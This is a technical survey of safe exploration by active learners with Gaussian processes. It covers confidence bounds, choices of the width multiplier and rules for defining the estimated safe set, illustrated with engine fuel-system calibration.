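# Safe exploration by active learners when safety is measured with noise

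## The problem of testing an unknown system without crossing a safety limit

Safe exploration is the task of learning about an unknown system by experiment when some experiments would do harm and nobody knows beforehand exactly which ones. The experimenter is an active learner, an algorithm that chooses which input to measure next. It must stay within a safety limit, but it can find out where that limit lies only through its own noisy measurements. Engineers face this problem when they tune engines and robots, as do physicians when they try new therapy settings on a patient.

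This problem arises when engineers calibrate a combustion engine. They increasingly adjust its control unit using models fitted to measured data, which partly replace prototype vehicles. In *Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments*, a dissertation from Bosch Engineering, Schillinger (2019) requires that the measurements be as informative as possible for the model and that they not damage the engine. He studied, among other parts, the high-pressure fuel supply, in which a pump pushes fuel into a rail and injectors deliver it from there to the combustion chambers. With the engine at no load, this system has two inputs, engine speed and pump actuation, and one output, the rail pressure, which must not exceed a maximum. In a test on a real car, that maximum was 18 megapascals (MPa).

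The engineer learns something about the pressure from every pair of speed and actuation tried, but some pairs would push it over the limit. Zimmer, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning how to safely explore dynamic systems*, point out that experts can usually name the critical output level but do not know which inputs lead to it. An automatic cut-off will often catch a violation in time. Even then, according to Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues, the attempt stresses the engine, wastes measurement time and risks an emergency shutdown in the middle of a run. Their paper, *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System*, also shows how few measurements are available, putting normal industrial practice for a system of this complexity at about 25 points.

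### The formal problem

Each input x is here a pair of speed and actuation, and two unknown functions, f and g, depend on it. The learner wants to model or maximize the task output y = f(x) + noise. An input is safe when the safety function g(x) is at least the safety threshold h, and all safe inputs form the true safe set. The learner sees g only through readings z = g(x) + noise.

The learner starts from a seed set, a few inputs known to be safe, usually because a domain expert has identified them as such. In each round, it picks an input, receives y and z, and updates its model. Every input it measures should satisfy g(x) ≥ h, and measuring an input where g(x) is below h is a violation.

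An upper limit fits this form after a change of sign. Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues define g = 1 − p/p_max for the rail pressure p and set h = 0, so with an 18 MPa limit, a pressure of 9 MPa gives g = 0.5 and a pressure of 18 MPa gives g = 0. For systems with several limits, *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) gives each limit its own safety function and threshold, and an input counts as safe only if it meets every threshold. The safety function may be based on the task output, as with the rail pressure, or on a largely unrelated quantity. Zimmer and colleagues, for example, modeled the hydrocarbons and oxygen in an engine's exhaust while keeping the engine's temperature below a limit.

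The method needs the seed set. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) note in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* that without any knowledge of the function, there is no place to begin. Their safety theorem assumes that every seed input is safe, and their algorithm does not check this. If the expert is wrong about the seed, the theorem does not guarantee safety.

Sui and colleagues require the true value g(x) to stay at or above h, whereas Li and colleagues apply the rule to the noisy reading z. The difference matters near the limit. When g(x) equals h, symmetric noise puts half of the readings below h, even though the input is safe under the rule for g.

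### Why the promise is a probability

Before the learner measures g at an input, it can only infer the value there from measurements at other inputs. Sui and colleagues observe that even repeated experiments at the same input reveal the function only up to some statistical margin ±ε. More readings shrink this margin but never remove it. If the noise on a pressure reading has a standard deviation of 0.3 MPa, the average of nine readings still has a standard deviation of 0.1 MPa, and the average of 900 readings has one of 0.01 MPa.

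Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* that no learner in this position can pick inputs that are certain to be safe. Schillinger likewise argues, from the practical side, that no method can guarantee it will never cross a boundary that is not yet known, so the test bench also needs its own supervision.

The promise therefore becomes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every input measured during the run satisfies g(x) ≥ h, where δ is the failure probability. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, stress that this probability concerns the process that generates the data, above all the noise, while the unknown function stays fixed. With δ = 0.05, if the whole measurement campaign were repeated many times on the same engine with fresh noise, at most one campaign in twenty should contain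 any violation.

Engineers often use a weaker guarantee that covers each measurement separately. Zimmer and colleagues compute the probability that each candidate input's safety value is acceptable, and measure there only if this probability exceeds a level set by the user. They recommend a level close to 1 if a violation means a crash or an explosion, and a lower level if it means an unwanted shutdown. A level of 0.95 for each measurement allows up to five violations on average in a campaign of 100. The risk implied by a 95 percent guarantee therefore depends heavily on whether it applies to each measurement or to the whole campaign.

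### Gaussian processes and the assumptions behind them

A reading at one input tells us about nearby inputs only if g varies with some regularity. Nearly all work in this field models that regularity with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model over functions. A GP treats the function values at any finite set of inputs as jointly normally distributed. At each input x, it gives a mean μ(x), which estimates g(x), and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures the uncertainty of that estimate.

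The kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the GP correlates the values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = σ₀² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2λ²),

where σ₀ is the standard deviation before any data and λ is the length-scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change substantially. At a distance of one length-scale the correlation is 0.61. At two it is 0.14, and at three it has dropped to 0.01.

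On a graph of g against engine speed, suppose there are three readings close together near 2,000 revolutions per minute. The GP's estimate is a line that passes near the readings, with a band around it. The band is narrow at the readings but never closes, because they are noisy. It widens to the right of the last reading. About three length-scales further on, it is almost as wide as it was before any measurements, and the line has drifted back to its starting value, usually zero. The learner compares h with the lower edge of the band, μ(x) − βσ(x), where the width multiplier β is the number of standard deviations from the line to either edge. The lower edge can lie above h close to the data but falls below it far away, so the learner has to work outward from its seed set in short steps.

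However, a GP alone does not justify the safety guarantee. It models g as a random draw from a distribution over functions, but the engine being tested has one fixed g. A guarantee for that function requires an assumption about how irregular it can be, and two such assumptions are common.

A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast g can change per unit of distance: |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the two inputs. Suppose that at a given pump actuation the rail pressure changes by at most 1 MPa per 100 revolutions per minute (rpm). If the pressure is 15 MPa at 2,000 rpm, then it stays within the 18 MPa limit at every speed from 1,700 to 2,300 rpm.

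The other is a bound on the RKHS norm. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at various inputs, along with the limits of such sums. For a function Σ αₙ k(·, xₙ), the squared norm is Σₙ Σₘ αₙ αₘ k(xₙ, xₘ). The norm measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. With a squared exponential kernel and σ₀ = 1, a function that falls from +1 to −1 over three length-scales has a norm of at least 1.4. The minimum rises to 2.3 if the fall happens within one length-scale, and to 8.1 within a quarter of a length-scale.

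Many safety guarantees require the user to supply an upper bound on this norm before the first measurement, and β depends on that bound. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that a bound that is too high makes the learner over-cautious, while one that is too low can lead it to unsafe inputs. Fiedler and colleagues regard the norm bound as a central obstacle to real use, because it is very hard to derive from anything an engineer knows about a machine. They prefer to base safety on L, which has a plain physical meaning as a maximum rate of change. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that users do not know L either, and that estimating it is about as hard as estimating the norm. The objection is fair when L must be estimated from data, and Fiedler and colleagues themselves warn that the measurements this takes would already have to be safe. It is weaker where physics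 or a simulator gives a trustworthy bound on L in advance.

### Three problems that look the same

Bayesian optimization searches for the best input of an unknown function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, using a probability model, usually a GP. Its constrained version is easily confused with safe exploration because it also has to learn an unknown constraint from noisy readings. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. In constrained optimization, only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint, and the search may violate it along the way. A standard method multiplies the expected improvement at an input by the probability that the input is feasible. Li and colleagues point out that such methods keep unsafe inputs among the candidates. An input that is probably unsafe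 but very promising can therefore still be chosen. That is acceptable if a violation means that a controller tracks its target badly for one trial. Some variants fall between constrained optimization and safe exploration, allowing a limited number of failures during the search.

Finding the edge of the safe set resembles level-set estimation, which looks for the inputs where a function crosses a given value. However, level-set methods sample on both sides of the threshold, as Sui and colleagues note, and a safe learner must stay on the safe side. This is a good reason to record numbers instead of pass-or-fail labels, because a safe measurement, such as a pressure of 17 MPa, can then warn that the limit is near. Schillinger compared several ways of drawing the boundary on an artificial example with 80 points. A two-class classifier separated safe from unsafe points well but needed examples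 of both, while a GP fitted to the numerical safety values did equally well using only the safe points.

In crash-tolerant search, an experiment may fail and return only the fact that it failed. Stenger and colleagues give the example of an unstable controller, where someone has to stop the trial early. Fiedler and colleagues would not use a strictly safe method for a robot whose falls break nothing. They argue that a few falls are acceptable in that case because bolder exploration can lead to a better result.

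Whether a limit may be crossed during testing depends on the harm that crossing it would cause, and one machine can have limits of both kinds. Schillinger gives the example of a water basin with an inlet valve. The basin must never overflow, but it may briefly run dry. An engineer can therefore find the smallest usable valve opening by closing the valve slowly until the basin empties. The engineer can't find the largest usable opening the same way, because the basin would overflow and flood the room.

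### Two goals and the two papers of 2015

Safe active learning and safe Bayesian optimization collect data for different purposes. Safe active learning aims to model the task output accurately across the whole safe region, so it tends to measure where that model is most uncertain. Safe Bayesian optimization searches for the best safe input it can reach and can neglect safe regions that are unlikely to contain it. Li and colleagues describe the two procedures as otherwise similar, and both measure only at inputs that a safety model classifies as safe. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) treat them as instances of one problem and criticize earlier algorithms for learning about the safety of every input, including those irrelevant to the goal.

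Both lines of work go back to 2015. On the active-learning side, *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2015) was motivated by combustion engines and gas turbines. It uses one GP to model the task output and a second, a classifier, to distinguish safe regions from unsafe ones, and it derives an upper bound on the probability of failure. It tests the method on holding up an inverted pendulum.

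Sui and colleagues approached the problem from optimization. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the maximum of a function, but the function's value must be at least h at every input it measures. They tried it on simulated functions, movie ratings and recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern of electrical stimulation is often painful. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt measures only safe inputs and, after enough rounds, identifies an input whose value is within ε of the best that any safe learner with accuracy ε could reach.

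Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues then applied the method of Schreiter and colleagues to the fuel system of a real car, to their knowledge the method's first trial on real hardware. They replaced the classifier with an ordinary GP fitted to the measured pressure, because a learner that starts deep inside the safe region is likely to collect only "safe" labels at first, and standard training cannot extract a sensible length-scale from those.

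## From noisy measurements to a confidence interval

Once the learner has fitted a GP to the measured safety values, it can compute the lower confidence bound μ(x) − βσ(x) at any input, including inputs it has never measured. Two standard formulas give the mean μ(x) and the standard deviation σ(x). The width multiplier β is harder to choose, and published formulas for it can differ by a factor of a hundred on the same data.

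### The mean and the variance

Suppose the learner has taken readings z₁, …, zₜ at the inputs x₁, …, xₜ, and the noise on each reading is normal with variance s². Suppose also that the GP's mean before any data, the prior mean, is zero. After the readings, the GP's mean and variance at an input x are

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + s²I)⁻¹ zₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + s²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x).

The vector zₜ lists the readings. The vector kₜ(x) lists the kernel values between x and each measured input, so a reading taken far from x has almost no influence there. The matrix Kₜ contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, which makes two readings taken close together count for less than two independent ones. The term k(x, x) is the variance before any data, and the rest of the second formula is how much the readings reduce it.

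The noise variance s² appears only on the diagonal of Kₜ + s²I because noise adds s² to the variance of each reading and is independent across readings. A larger s² gives every reading less weight and leaves σₜ²(x) larger. The term k(x, x) does not include s² because σₜ(x) measures uncertainty about g(x), not about the next reading. The variance for predicting the next reading is σₜ²(x) + s².

The readings affect the mean but not the variance, which depends only on where the learner has measured. The learner can therefore work out in advance how much a planned measurement will narrow the interval. But the interval does not widen when the readings scatter more than s² allows, so the formulas give no protection against a wrong noise variance. As Li and colleagues describe, users typically fit s² and the kernel's parameters together, choosing the values that make the observed readings most probable.

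### Why one good reading may not be enough

Take a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.25, a threshold h = 0 and β = 2. The learner measures at one input n times and the readings average z̄. At that input the two formulas reduce to

μ = n z̄ / (n + 0.25) and σ² = 0.25 / (n + 0.25).

A single reading of 1 gives a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.447. The lower bound is 0.8 − 2 × 0.447 = −0.09, which is below the threshold, so the learner cannot certify the input it just measured, even though the reading was two noise standard deviations above the threshold. Two readings averaging 1 raise the lower bound to 0.22. Four readings with the same average give a mean of 0.94, a standard deviation of 0.24 and a lower bound of 0.46.

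A safe learner may therefore have to measure again at an input it has already tried, to confirm that the input is safe. It can do so at the seed inputs because it relies on the expert's judgement that they are safe. For instance, *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) keeps the seed in the estimated safe set whatever its lower bound. But with the 25 or so measurements usual for the fuel system, a learner that took four readings per input could cover only six inputs. The repeat readings can also be at nearby inputs, because under the squared exponential kernel the function values at two inputs a tenth of a length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.995, and a reading at one is almost as good as a reading at the other.

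Repeating a measurement also does little to reduce uncertainty further away. One length-scale from the measured input, the standard deviation is 0.84 after one reading and 0.81 after four, and no number of repeats can bring it below 0.79. Repetition also helps less if the safety rule applies to the noisy reading, as it does for Li and colleagues. At the measured input, the standard deviation of the next reading is 0.67 after one measurement and 0.56 after four, and it can never fall below the noise's standard deviation of 0.5.

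With so few data, the result depends heavily on what the user assumed beforehand. If the prior mean is not zero, the formula for μ subtracts it from the readings and then adds it back. A prior mean of 1 would raise the lower bound after one reading from −0.09 to 0.11, so the learner would certify the input. With a prior mean of −1, the bound would be −0.29. If the user set the noise variance to 0.05 when it was really 0.25, the same reading would give a lower bound of 0.52, which is higher than the correct model gives after four readings.

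### All inputs and all rounds together

If the GP is an accurate model of g, the interval μ(x) ± 2σ(x) contains g(x) with a probability of about 95 percent for a single input chosen without regard to the readings. A learner that compares 1,000 candidate inputs with the threshold computes 1,000 intervals, and on average about 45 of them miss the true value. In roughly half of these, the lower bound is too high. These errors are dangerous because the learner measures only where the lower bound exceeds h, so it tends to select inputs whose safety it has overestimated. The learner also computes new intervals in each round, and any of them may miss the true value.

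What the learner needs is a sequence of multipliers βₜ for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|g(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) for all inputs x and all rounds t.

Whenever this holds, every input with a lower bound of at least h is truly safe, however the learner chooses among them. Statisticians call such a bound uniform, as opposed to pointwise.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, derived a uniform bound for a finite set of N inputs by adding up the chances of error. A normal variable lies more than β standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−β²/2). Multiplying by N bounds the chance of any error in one round. They then allotted round t the share 6δ/(π²t²) of the failure probability, because these shares add up to δ over infinitely many rounds. Solving for β gives

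β² = 2 ln(N π² t² / 6δ).

With 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, β is 4.6 in the first round, 5.5 in the tenth and 6.0 in the fiftieth. So covering every input and every round makes the interval two to three times as wide as the pointwise one. Srinivas and colleagues found that their algorithm did better in simulations when they divided β² by five. But they were optimizing without a safety limit, so an interval that was too narrow could only make the search less efficient.

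Adding up the chances makes the interval wider than necessary when the inputs lie close together, because the errors at neighboring inputs are nearly the same. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) instead chooses β so that the largest error over the whole domain, measured in standard deviations, exceeds β only with the allowed probability. The exact value has no closed formula, so the paper offers an analytic upper bound and an estimate from whole functions sampled from the fitted GP. Both are valid for a single data set, so an active learner that recomputes β every round would still have to divide δ among the rounds.

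### Random functions and fixed functions

The bounds so far are Bayesian, so they treat g as a random draw from the GP. Their 95 percent coverage is an average over the functions the GP could produce, and the coverage for a particular function can be quite different.

In the single-reading example, μ is 0.8 times the reading, so the GP pulls every estimate toward the prior mean of zero. If g(x) is really 3, μ is 2.4 on average, and over many repetitions with fresh noise the interval μ ± 2σ contains the true value only 77 percent of the time. If g(x) is 0, the interval contains it 97 percent of the time. The rate is 95 percent when averaged over values drawn from the prior, but it can be much lower for an engine whose true value is unusual under that prior. The pull is dangerous when g(x) lies below the prior mean, because the GP then tends to overestimate safety.

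In a frequentist guarantee, only the noise is random. The guarantee applies to every function whose RKHS norm is at most B, even one that would be an unusual draw from the GP. The GP is then used to compute μ and σ. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, call it "only an aid to algorithm design".

Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a function drawn from a GP is rougher than the functions in the kernel's RKHS and has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, so no finite B bounds its norm. For a single machine, the frequentist guarantee is more relevant, and SafeOpt offers this kind. The Bayesian guarantee does not need B, but the user has to believe that the GP describes the population the machine came from.

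### Information gain

Frequentist formulas for β depend on how much the readings can reveal about g. For a given set of measured inputs, the information gain is

½ ln det(I + Kₜ/s²),

which is the reduction in the GP's uncertainty about g, measured in natural-log units. The maximum information gain γₜ is the largest value this can take for any choice of t inputs. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, one reading gains 0.80. Four readings at the same input gain 1.42 in total, while four at inputs so far apart that they are practically uncorrelated gain 3.22.

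Sui and colleagues describe γₜ as the effective degrees of freedom of the kernel. A model flexible enough to fit the readings closely can also fit their noise, so it needs a wider interval.

How fast γₜ grows depends on the kernel. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, Srinivas and colleagues showed that it grows no faster than (ln t)^(d+1). For the Matérn kernel, which has a smoothness parameter ν and is often used for rougher functions, their upper bound was t^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))), up to a logarithmic factor. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (2026) cites a recent proof that this bound is loose and the true rate is t^(d/(2ν+d)). For d = 2 and ν = 2.5, the exponent falls from 0.55 to 0.29.

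Growth rates for γₜ leave out the constants, but a learner running real experiments needs a numerical value. Finding the t most informative inputs exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Srinivas and colleagues approximate them by repeatedly adding the input with the largest σ. The resulting set achieves at least 63 percent of the maximum information gain, so dividing its gain by 0.63 gives an upper bound on γₜ. Since σ does not depend on the readings, the user can compute this bound before the first experiment.

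### Formulas for the width multiplier

For SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues adopted a frequentist result of Srinivas and colleagues:

β² = 2B + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ).

In this formula, B bounds the squared norm of g. The noise must have mean zero given everything that has happened so far and must never exceed a fixed size, which rules out normally distributed noise. With B = 1, γₜ = 5, t = 10 and δ = 0.05, β² is about 223,000 and β is about 470. The norm bound contributes 2 to β², and the rest comes from the noise term, whose factor of 300 and cubed logarithm result from the method of proof.

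With β = 470, the learner could certify an input where g is 1 above the threshold only after the standard deviation there fell to about 0.002. In the running example, where the noise never exceeds 0.5, that would take about two million readings at that input, even if γₜ stayed at 5. A learner that used this β would therefore never leave its seed set, although the guarantee is valid.

Chowdhury and Gopalan proved that most of this width is unnecessary. Their multiplier for round t is

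β = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where B now bounds the norm itself. The noise has to be R-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Normal noise qualifies, and so does any zero-mean noise that stays between −R and R. With the same B, γ and δ as before and R = 1, β is 5.2.

The two terms cover two sources of error. Even with perfect readings, μ would differ from g because the GP pulls its estimates toward zero, and this error is at most Bσ(x). Noise adds a second error, which the term with R covers. This error is difficult to bound because an active learner's choice of each input depends on earlier noise, so the standard results for inputs fixed in advance do not apply. Chowdhury and Gopalan dealt with this by proving a new inequality for sums of noise terms whose weights depend on the learner's past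 choices.

Their formula still charges the learner for the most informative inputs it could have chosen, even if it spent its time repeating measurements. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, observed that β only has to be known once the readings are in, and so it can depend on the inputs actually measured. In their later paper on SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues note that results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, published in 2012, already imply a slightly better formula of this kind:

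β = B + (R/s) √(ln det(I + Kₜ/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The logarithm of the determinant is twice the information gain of the actual measurements, and the learner can compute it directly from the kernel matrix. The formula requires the same sub-Gaussian noise and norm bound. Few people in machine learning used the thesis result, and according to Fiedler and colleagues, *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) rediscovered it.

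The table applies each formula to the running example, in which the readings at one input average 1 and h = 0. It assumes B = 1, δ = 0.05, noise within ±0.5 and an input space wide enough to contain many uncorrelated inputs. The first row is the constant that many applications use instead of a formula, according to Stenger and colleagues.

| Choice of β | β after four readings | Lower bound after four readings | Readings needed to certify the input |
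|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 0.46 | 2 |
| Sui and colleagues | 343 | −82 | about 2 million, if γ stays at 5 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 2.6 | −0.4 | 10 |
| Determinant formula | 4.0 | −0.02 | 5 |

Chowdhury and Gopalan's β is smaller than the determinant formula's, but it gives a worse lower bound because their theorem requires the GP to use a noise variance slightly above 1, whatever the real noise is, which nearly doubles σ. A multiplier is therefore only meaningful together with its GP settings. The determinant formula allows any positive s², although a poor choice widens the interval.

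Many experiments could take five readings instead of two, and evidence suggests that even the determinant formula gives wider intervals than necessary. In their 2021 paper, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions with a known norm and drew 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy readings for each. Their β ranged from 4.2 for δ = 0.1 to 5.0 for δ = 0.0001. The interval contained the entire function in every repetition, although δ = 0.1 would have permitted 1,000 failures per function. These values of β are too low, because the 2021 formula multiplies the root by R but omits the division by s that the later paper includes. The noise in the experiment had a standard deviation of 0.5. If s was also 0.5, the division would double the noise term and raise β from 4.2 to more than 6. Since even the narrower intervals never failed, the corrected ones would be much wider than these functions required. However,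 the guarantee has to cover the worst function with norm B, and Fiedler and colleagues warn that the method of generating test functions can favor certain shapes and so give misleading results.

Some of the slack comes from writing the interval as a single multiple of σ. Far from all data, μ is zero whatever the noise was, so noise cannot cause any error there. In the running example, g also stays between −1 and 1 because its norm is at most 1. The determinant formula still gives an interval of ±4 far from the data, because it multiplies the noise term by a σ close to 1. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) identifies this as the reason the thesis bound is too conservative in unexplored regions, and its own bounds were narrower in every scenario tested, with up to 1,000 data points. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024)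 proves that its bounds, with a suitable setting of one scale parameter, are always tighter than both the thesis bound and Chowdhury and Gopalan's. Tighter bounds matter more to a safe learner than to most users of GPs, because it has to decide about inputs at the edge of its data, where σ is large and any excess in β widens the interval most.

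## How the set of inputs judged safe is defined

The learner needs a rule for deciding, from the confidence interval at each input, whether it may measure there. The inputs that the rule allows form the estimated safe set. Published rules differ in how much the user must know beforehand. They also differ in what exactly must stay above the threshold, and many papers do not state this explicitly.

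### The confidence rule

Under the most common rule, the learner accepts an input x when its lower confidence bound reaches the threshold:

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h.

Suppose h = 0, β = 2, and the GP's estimate is 1.0 at two inputs, A and B. At A the standard deviation is 0.4, so the lower bound is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the learner may measure there. At B the standard deviation is 0.6, so the lower bound is −0.2 and the learner may not measure there. B could be as safe as A. If nearby measurements reduce B's standard deviation to 0.5 and leave the estimate unchanged, its lower bound rises to 0 and the learner may measure there too.

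The user has to supply the GP, meaning its kernel, prior mean and noise variance, and the multiplier β. (Li and colleagues write this multiplier as β^{1/2}, so a β of 4 in their paper is a β of 2 here.)

The rule is only as reliable as the GP, whose predictions revert to the prior far from all data. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the lower bound there is −2. A threshold of 0 therefore keeps the learner close to its data, but with a threshold of −2.5, every input would pass before the first measurement. Li and colleagues rule out such settings by requiring β to be larger than |h| divided by the prior standard deviation when the threshold h is negative. An engineer can end up in this situation by accident, because readings are commonly normalized. If the seed readings average 10 with a standard deviation of 2 and the limit is 5, the normalized limit is −2.5.

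### The probability rule

The rule behind the per-measurement guarantee described earlier is to accept x when

P(g(x) ≥ h) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the chance of a violation that the user will tolerate. Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, write the same condition as an upper limit α on the probability that x is unsafe. They compute this probability by integrating the GP's normal distribution over the safe values and subtracting the result from 1.

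This rule accepts exactly the same inputs as the confidence rule if α and β match. According to the GP, g(x) is normal with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), so

P(g(x) ≥ h) = Φ((μ(x) − h)/σ(x)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The probability is at least 1 − α when (μ(x) − h)/σ(x) is at least Φ⁻¹(1 − α). If α = 1 − Φ(β), then Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is just β, and rearranging gives μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h.

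A multiplier of 2 corresponds to α = 2.3 percent. This is half of the 4.6 percent chance that g(x) lies outside μ(x) ± 2σ(x), because a value above the upper edge is still safe. Input A is safe with a probability of 99.4 percent and passes. Input B is safe with a probability of 95.2 percent and fails, but it would pass if the required probability were 95 percent, or β = 1.64.

Schillinger gives 99 percent and 50 percent as typical requirements in his experiments. A 99 percent requirement means β = 2.33. A 50 percent requirement means β = 0, so the learner ignores its uncertainty and accepts any input where the estimate reaches the threshold.

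The stated probability of safety does not necessarily apply to the points an active learner picks, or to a whole campaign. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) uses a level of 97.7 percent, equivalent to two standard deviations, and states that this figure holds for a point drawn at random and independently. An active learner picks points based on earlier readings, so the proportion of its points that are safe may differ from 97.7 percent. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) note in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* that a constant β roughly limits the failure probability of each round, not of all rounds together.

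The conversion can also mislead in the other direction. The determinant formula in the previous section gave β = 4.0 for a failure probability of 5 percent over the whole run. That formula treats g as fixed and does not give the probability that a particular input is safe, so β = 4.0 cannot be read as a 0.003 percent risk at each input, as it would be under a probability rule.

### The Lipschitz rule

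SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, originally used a rule that certifies an input through one of its neighbors. Write ℓ(x) for the lower confidence bound at x. A new input x′ counts as safe if there is some input x, already judged safe, for which

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The left side is the value of g at x′ in the worst case, where g is as low at x as the interval permits and falls at the maximum rate L all the way to x′. In the earlier fuel-system example, a known pressure of 15 MPa at 2,000 rpm let the learner judge every speed from 1,700 to 2,300 rpm safe. If the interval for that pressure is instead 14 to 16 MPa, the learner must assume 16, and the range shrinks to 1,800 to 2,200 rpm.

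Whether this rule takes the learner further than the confidence rule depends on L and the number of readings. The table uses the example from the previous section, with a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.25, β = 2 and h = 0. All readings are taken at one input and average 1. The entries show how far from that input, in length-scales, the learner can certify other inputs as safe.

| Readings at the input | Confidence rule | Lipschitz rule, L = 1 per length-scale | Lipschitz rule, L = 2 per length-scale |
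|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Unlimited | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Repeated readings hardly extend the range of the confidence rule, whereas under the Lipschitz rule every increase in ℓ(x) buys distance.

SafeOpt needs a Lipschitz constant L in addition to the GP and the norm bound on which β depends. For some kernels, a user who trusts the norm bound can derive L from it instead of guessing. With the squared exponential kernel, a function whose norm is at most B can change by at most Bσ₀ per length-scale, where σ₀ is the prior standard deviation. In the table, L = 1 is therefore the right value for a function with a norm of up to 1. A value derived this way can be much larger than the function's real slope.

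A single Lipschitz constant L also has to hold where g is steepest, so the learner moves slowly even where g is nearly flat. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that a wrong constant can make the learner too cautious or lead it to unsafe inputs. They add that the kernel already describes how smooth the function is and is easier for users to specify than a Lipschitz constant.

### Sets that only grow and sets that can shrink

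New readings can lower the estimate at an input the learner has already accepted. Under the plain confidence rule, that input may then drop out of the estimated safe set. SafeOpt prevents this by intersecting the intervals at each input, keeping only the values that lie in the new interval and all earlier ones. The interval starts as all values from h upward at each seed input, and as the whole number line at all other inputs.

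At input A, the first interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8. Suppose a low reading nearby gives a new interval from −0.1 to 1.1. SafeOpt keeps the intersection of the two, which runs from 0.2 to 1.1, so the lower bound stays at 0.2 and A remains in the set. SafeOpt uses lower bounds to judge which inputs are safe, and these bounds never fall, so it never removes an input from the set.

Intersecting the intervals is valid because the guarantee covers all rounds together. With probability at least 1 − δ, g(x) lies in every interval, and therefore in their intersection. This no longer holds if the user replaces the calculated β with a constant such as 2. Each round then brings another chance that the lower bound is too high, and the learner keeps the highest lower bound it has computed. Two correct intervals always overlap, so an empty intersection also shows that at least one interval was wrong. This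 would happen if a later interval at A ran from −0.9 to 0.1, which does not overlap the first one. The engineer should then recheck the kernel, the noise variance and the norm bound.

Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that they need a growing set for their proof that the learner explores enough. For their experiments on a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, they dropped both the intersection and L, and used

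estimated safe set = seed set ∪ {x : μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h}.

Every input the learner measures is still provably safe with probability at least 1 − δ. But it becomes difficult to prove that the learner eventually covers the reachable safe set, the part of the input space that it could certify step by step from the seed. The advantage of this definition is that the learner can remove an input it previously judged safe. A would leave the set after the disappointing reading, which is what most engineers would want.

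Sui and colleagues had already proposed a compromise, in which an input passes if either its own lower bound or the Lipschitz rule certifies it:

max{ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′), ℓ(x′)} ≥ h.

The safety guarantee still holds, but the proven limit on the number of rounds is worse because it grows with the number of all inputs instead of the number of reachable ones. On a grid of 2,500 inputs of which 500 are reachable, that factor is about five times as large. According to the paper, this version is less sensitive to the choice of L, and in practice one can set L to infinity and rely on the intervals alone. The change helps only when L is too high, because an input can then also be judged safe by its own lower bound. If L is too low, the Lipschitz half of the rule still admits unsafe inputs, and the only remedy is to remove that half.

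### Several safety limits

When a machine has several limits, the usual approach is to fit a separate GP to each safety function and apply the test to all of them. If each test holds with probability 1 − α and the safety functions are independent, an input that passes all J tests meets all J limits with probability at least (1 − α)^J. With β = 2, this bound is 0.9772², or 95.5 percent, for two limits and 89.1 percent for five. Restoring it to 97.7 percent requires raising β to 2.28 for two limits and 2.6 for five.

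Assuming that the safety functions are independent strengthens the guarantee only slightly here. For two limits, adding the two risks gives a guarantee of 1 − 2α, or 95.45 percent, however the safety functions are related. Independence raises it to 95.50 percent.

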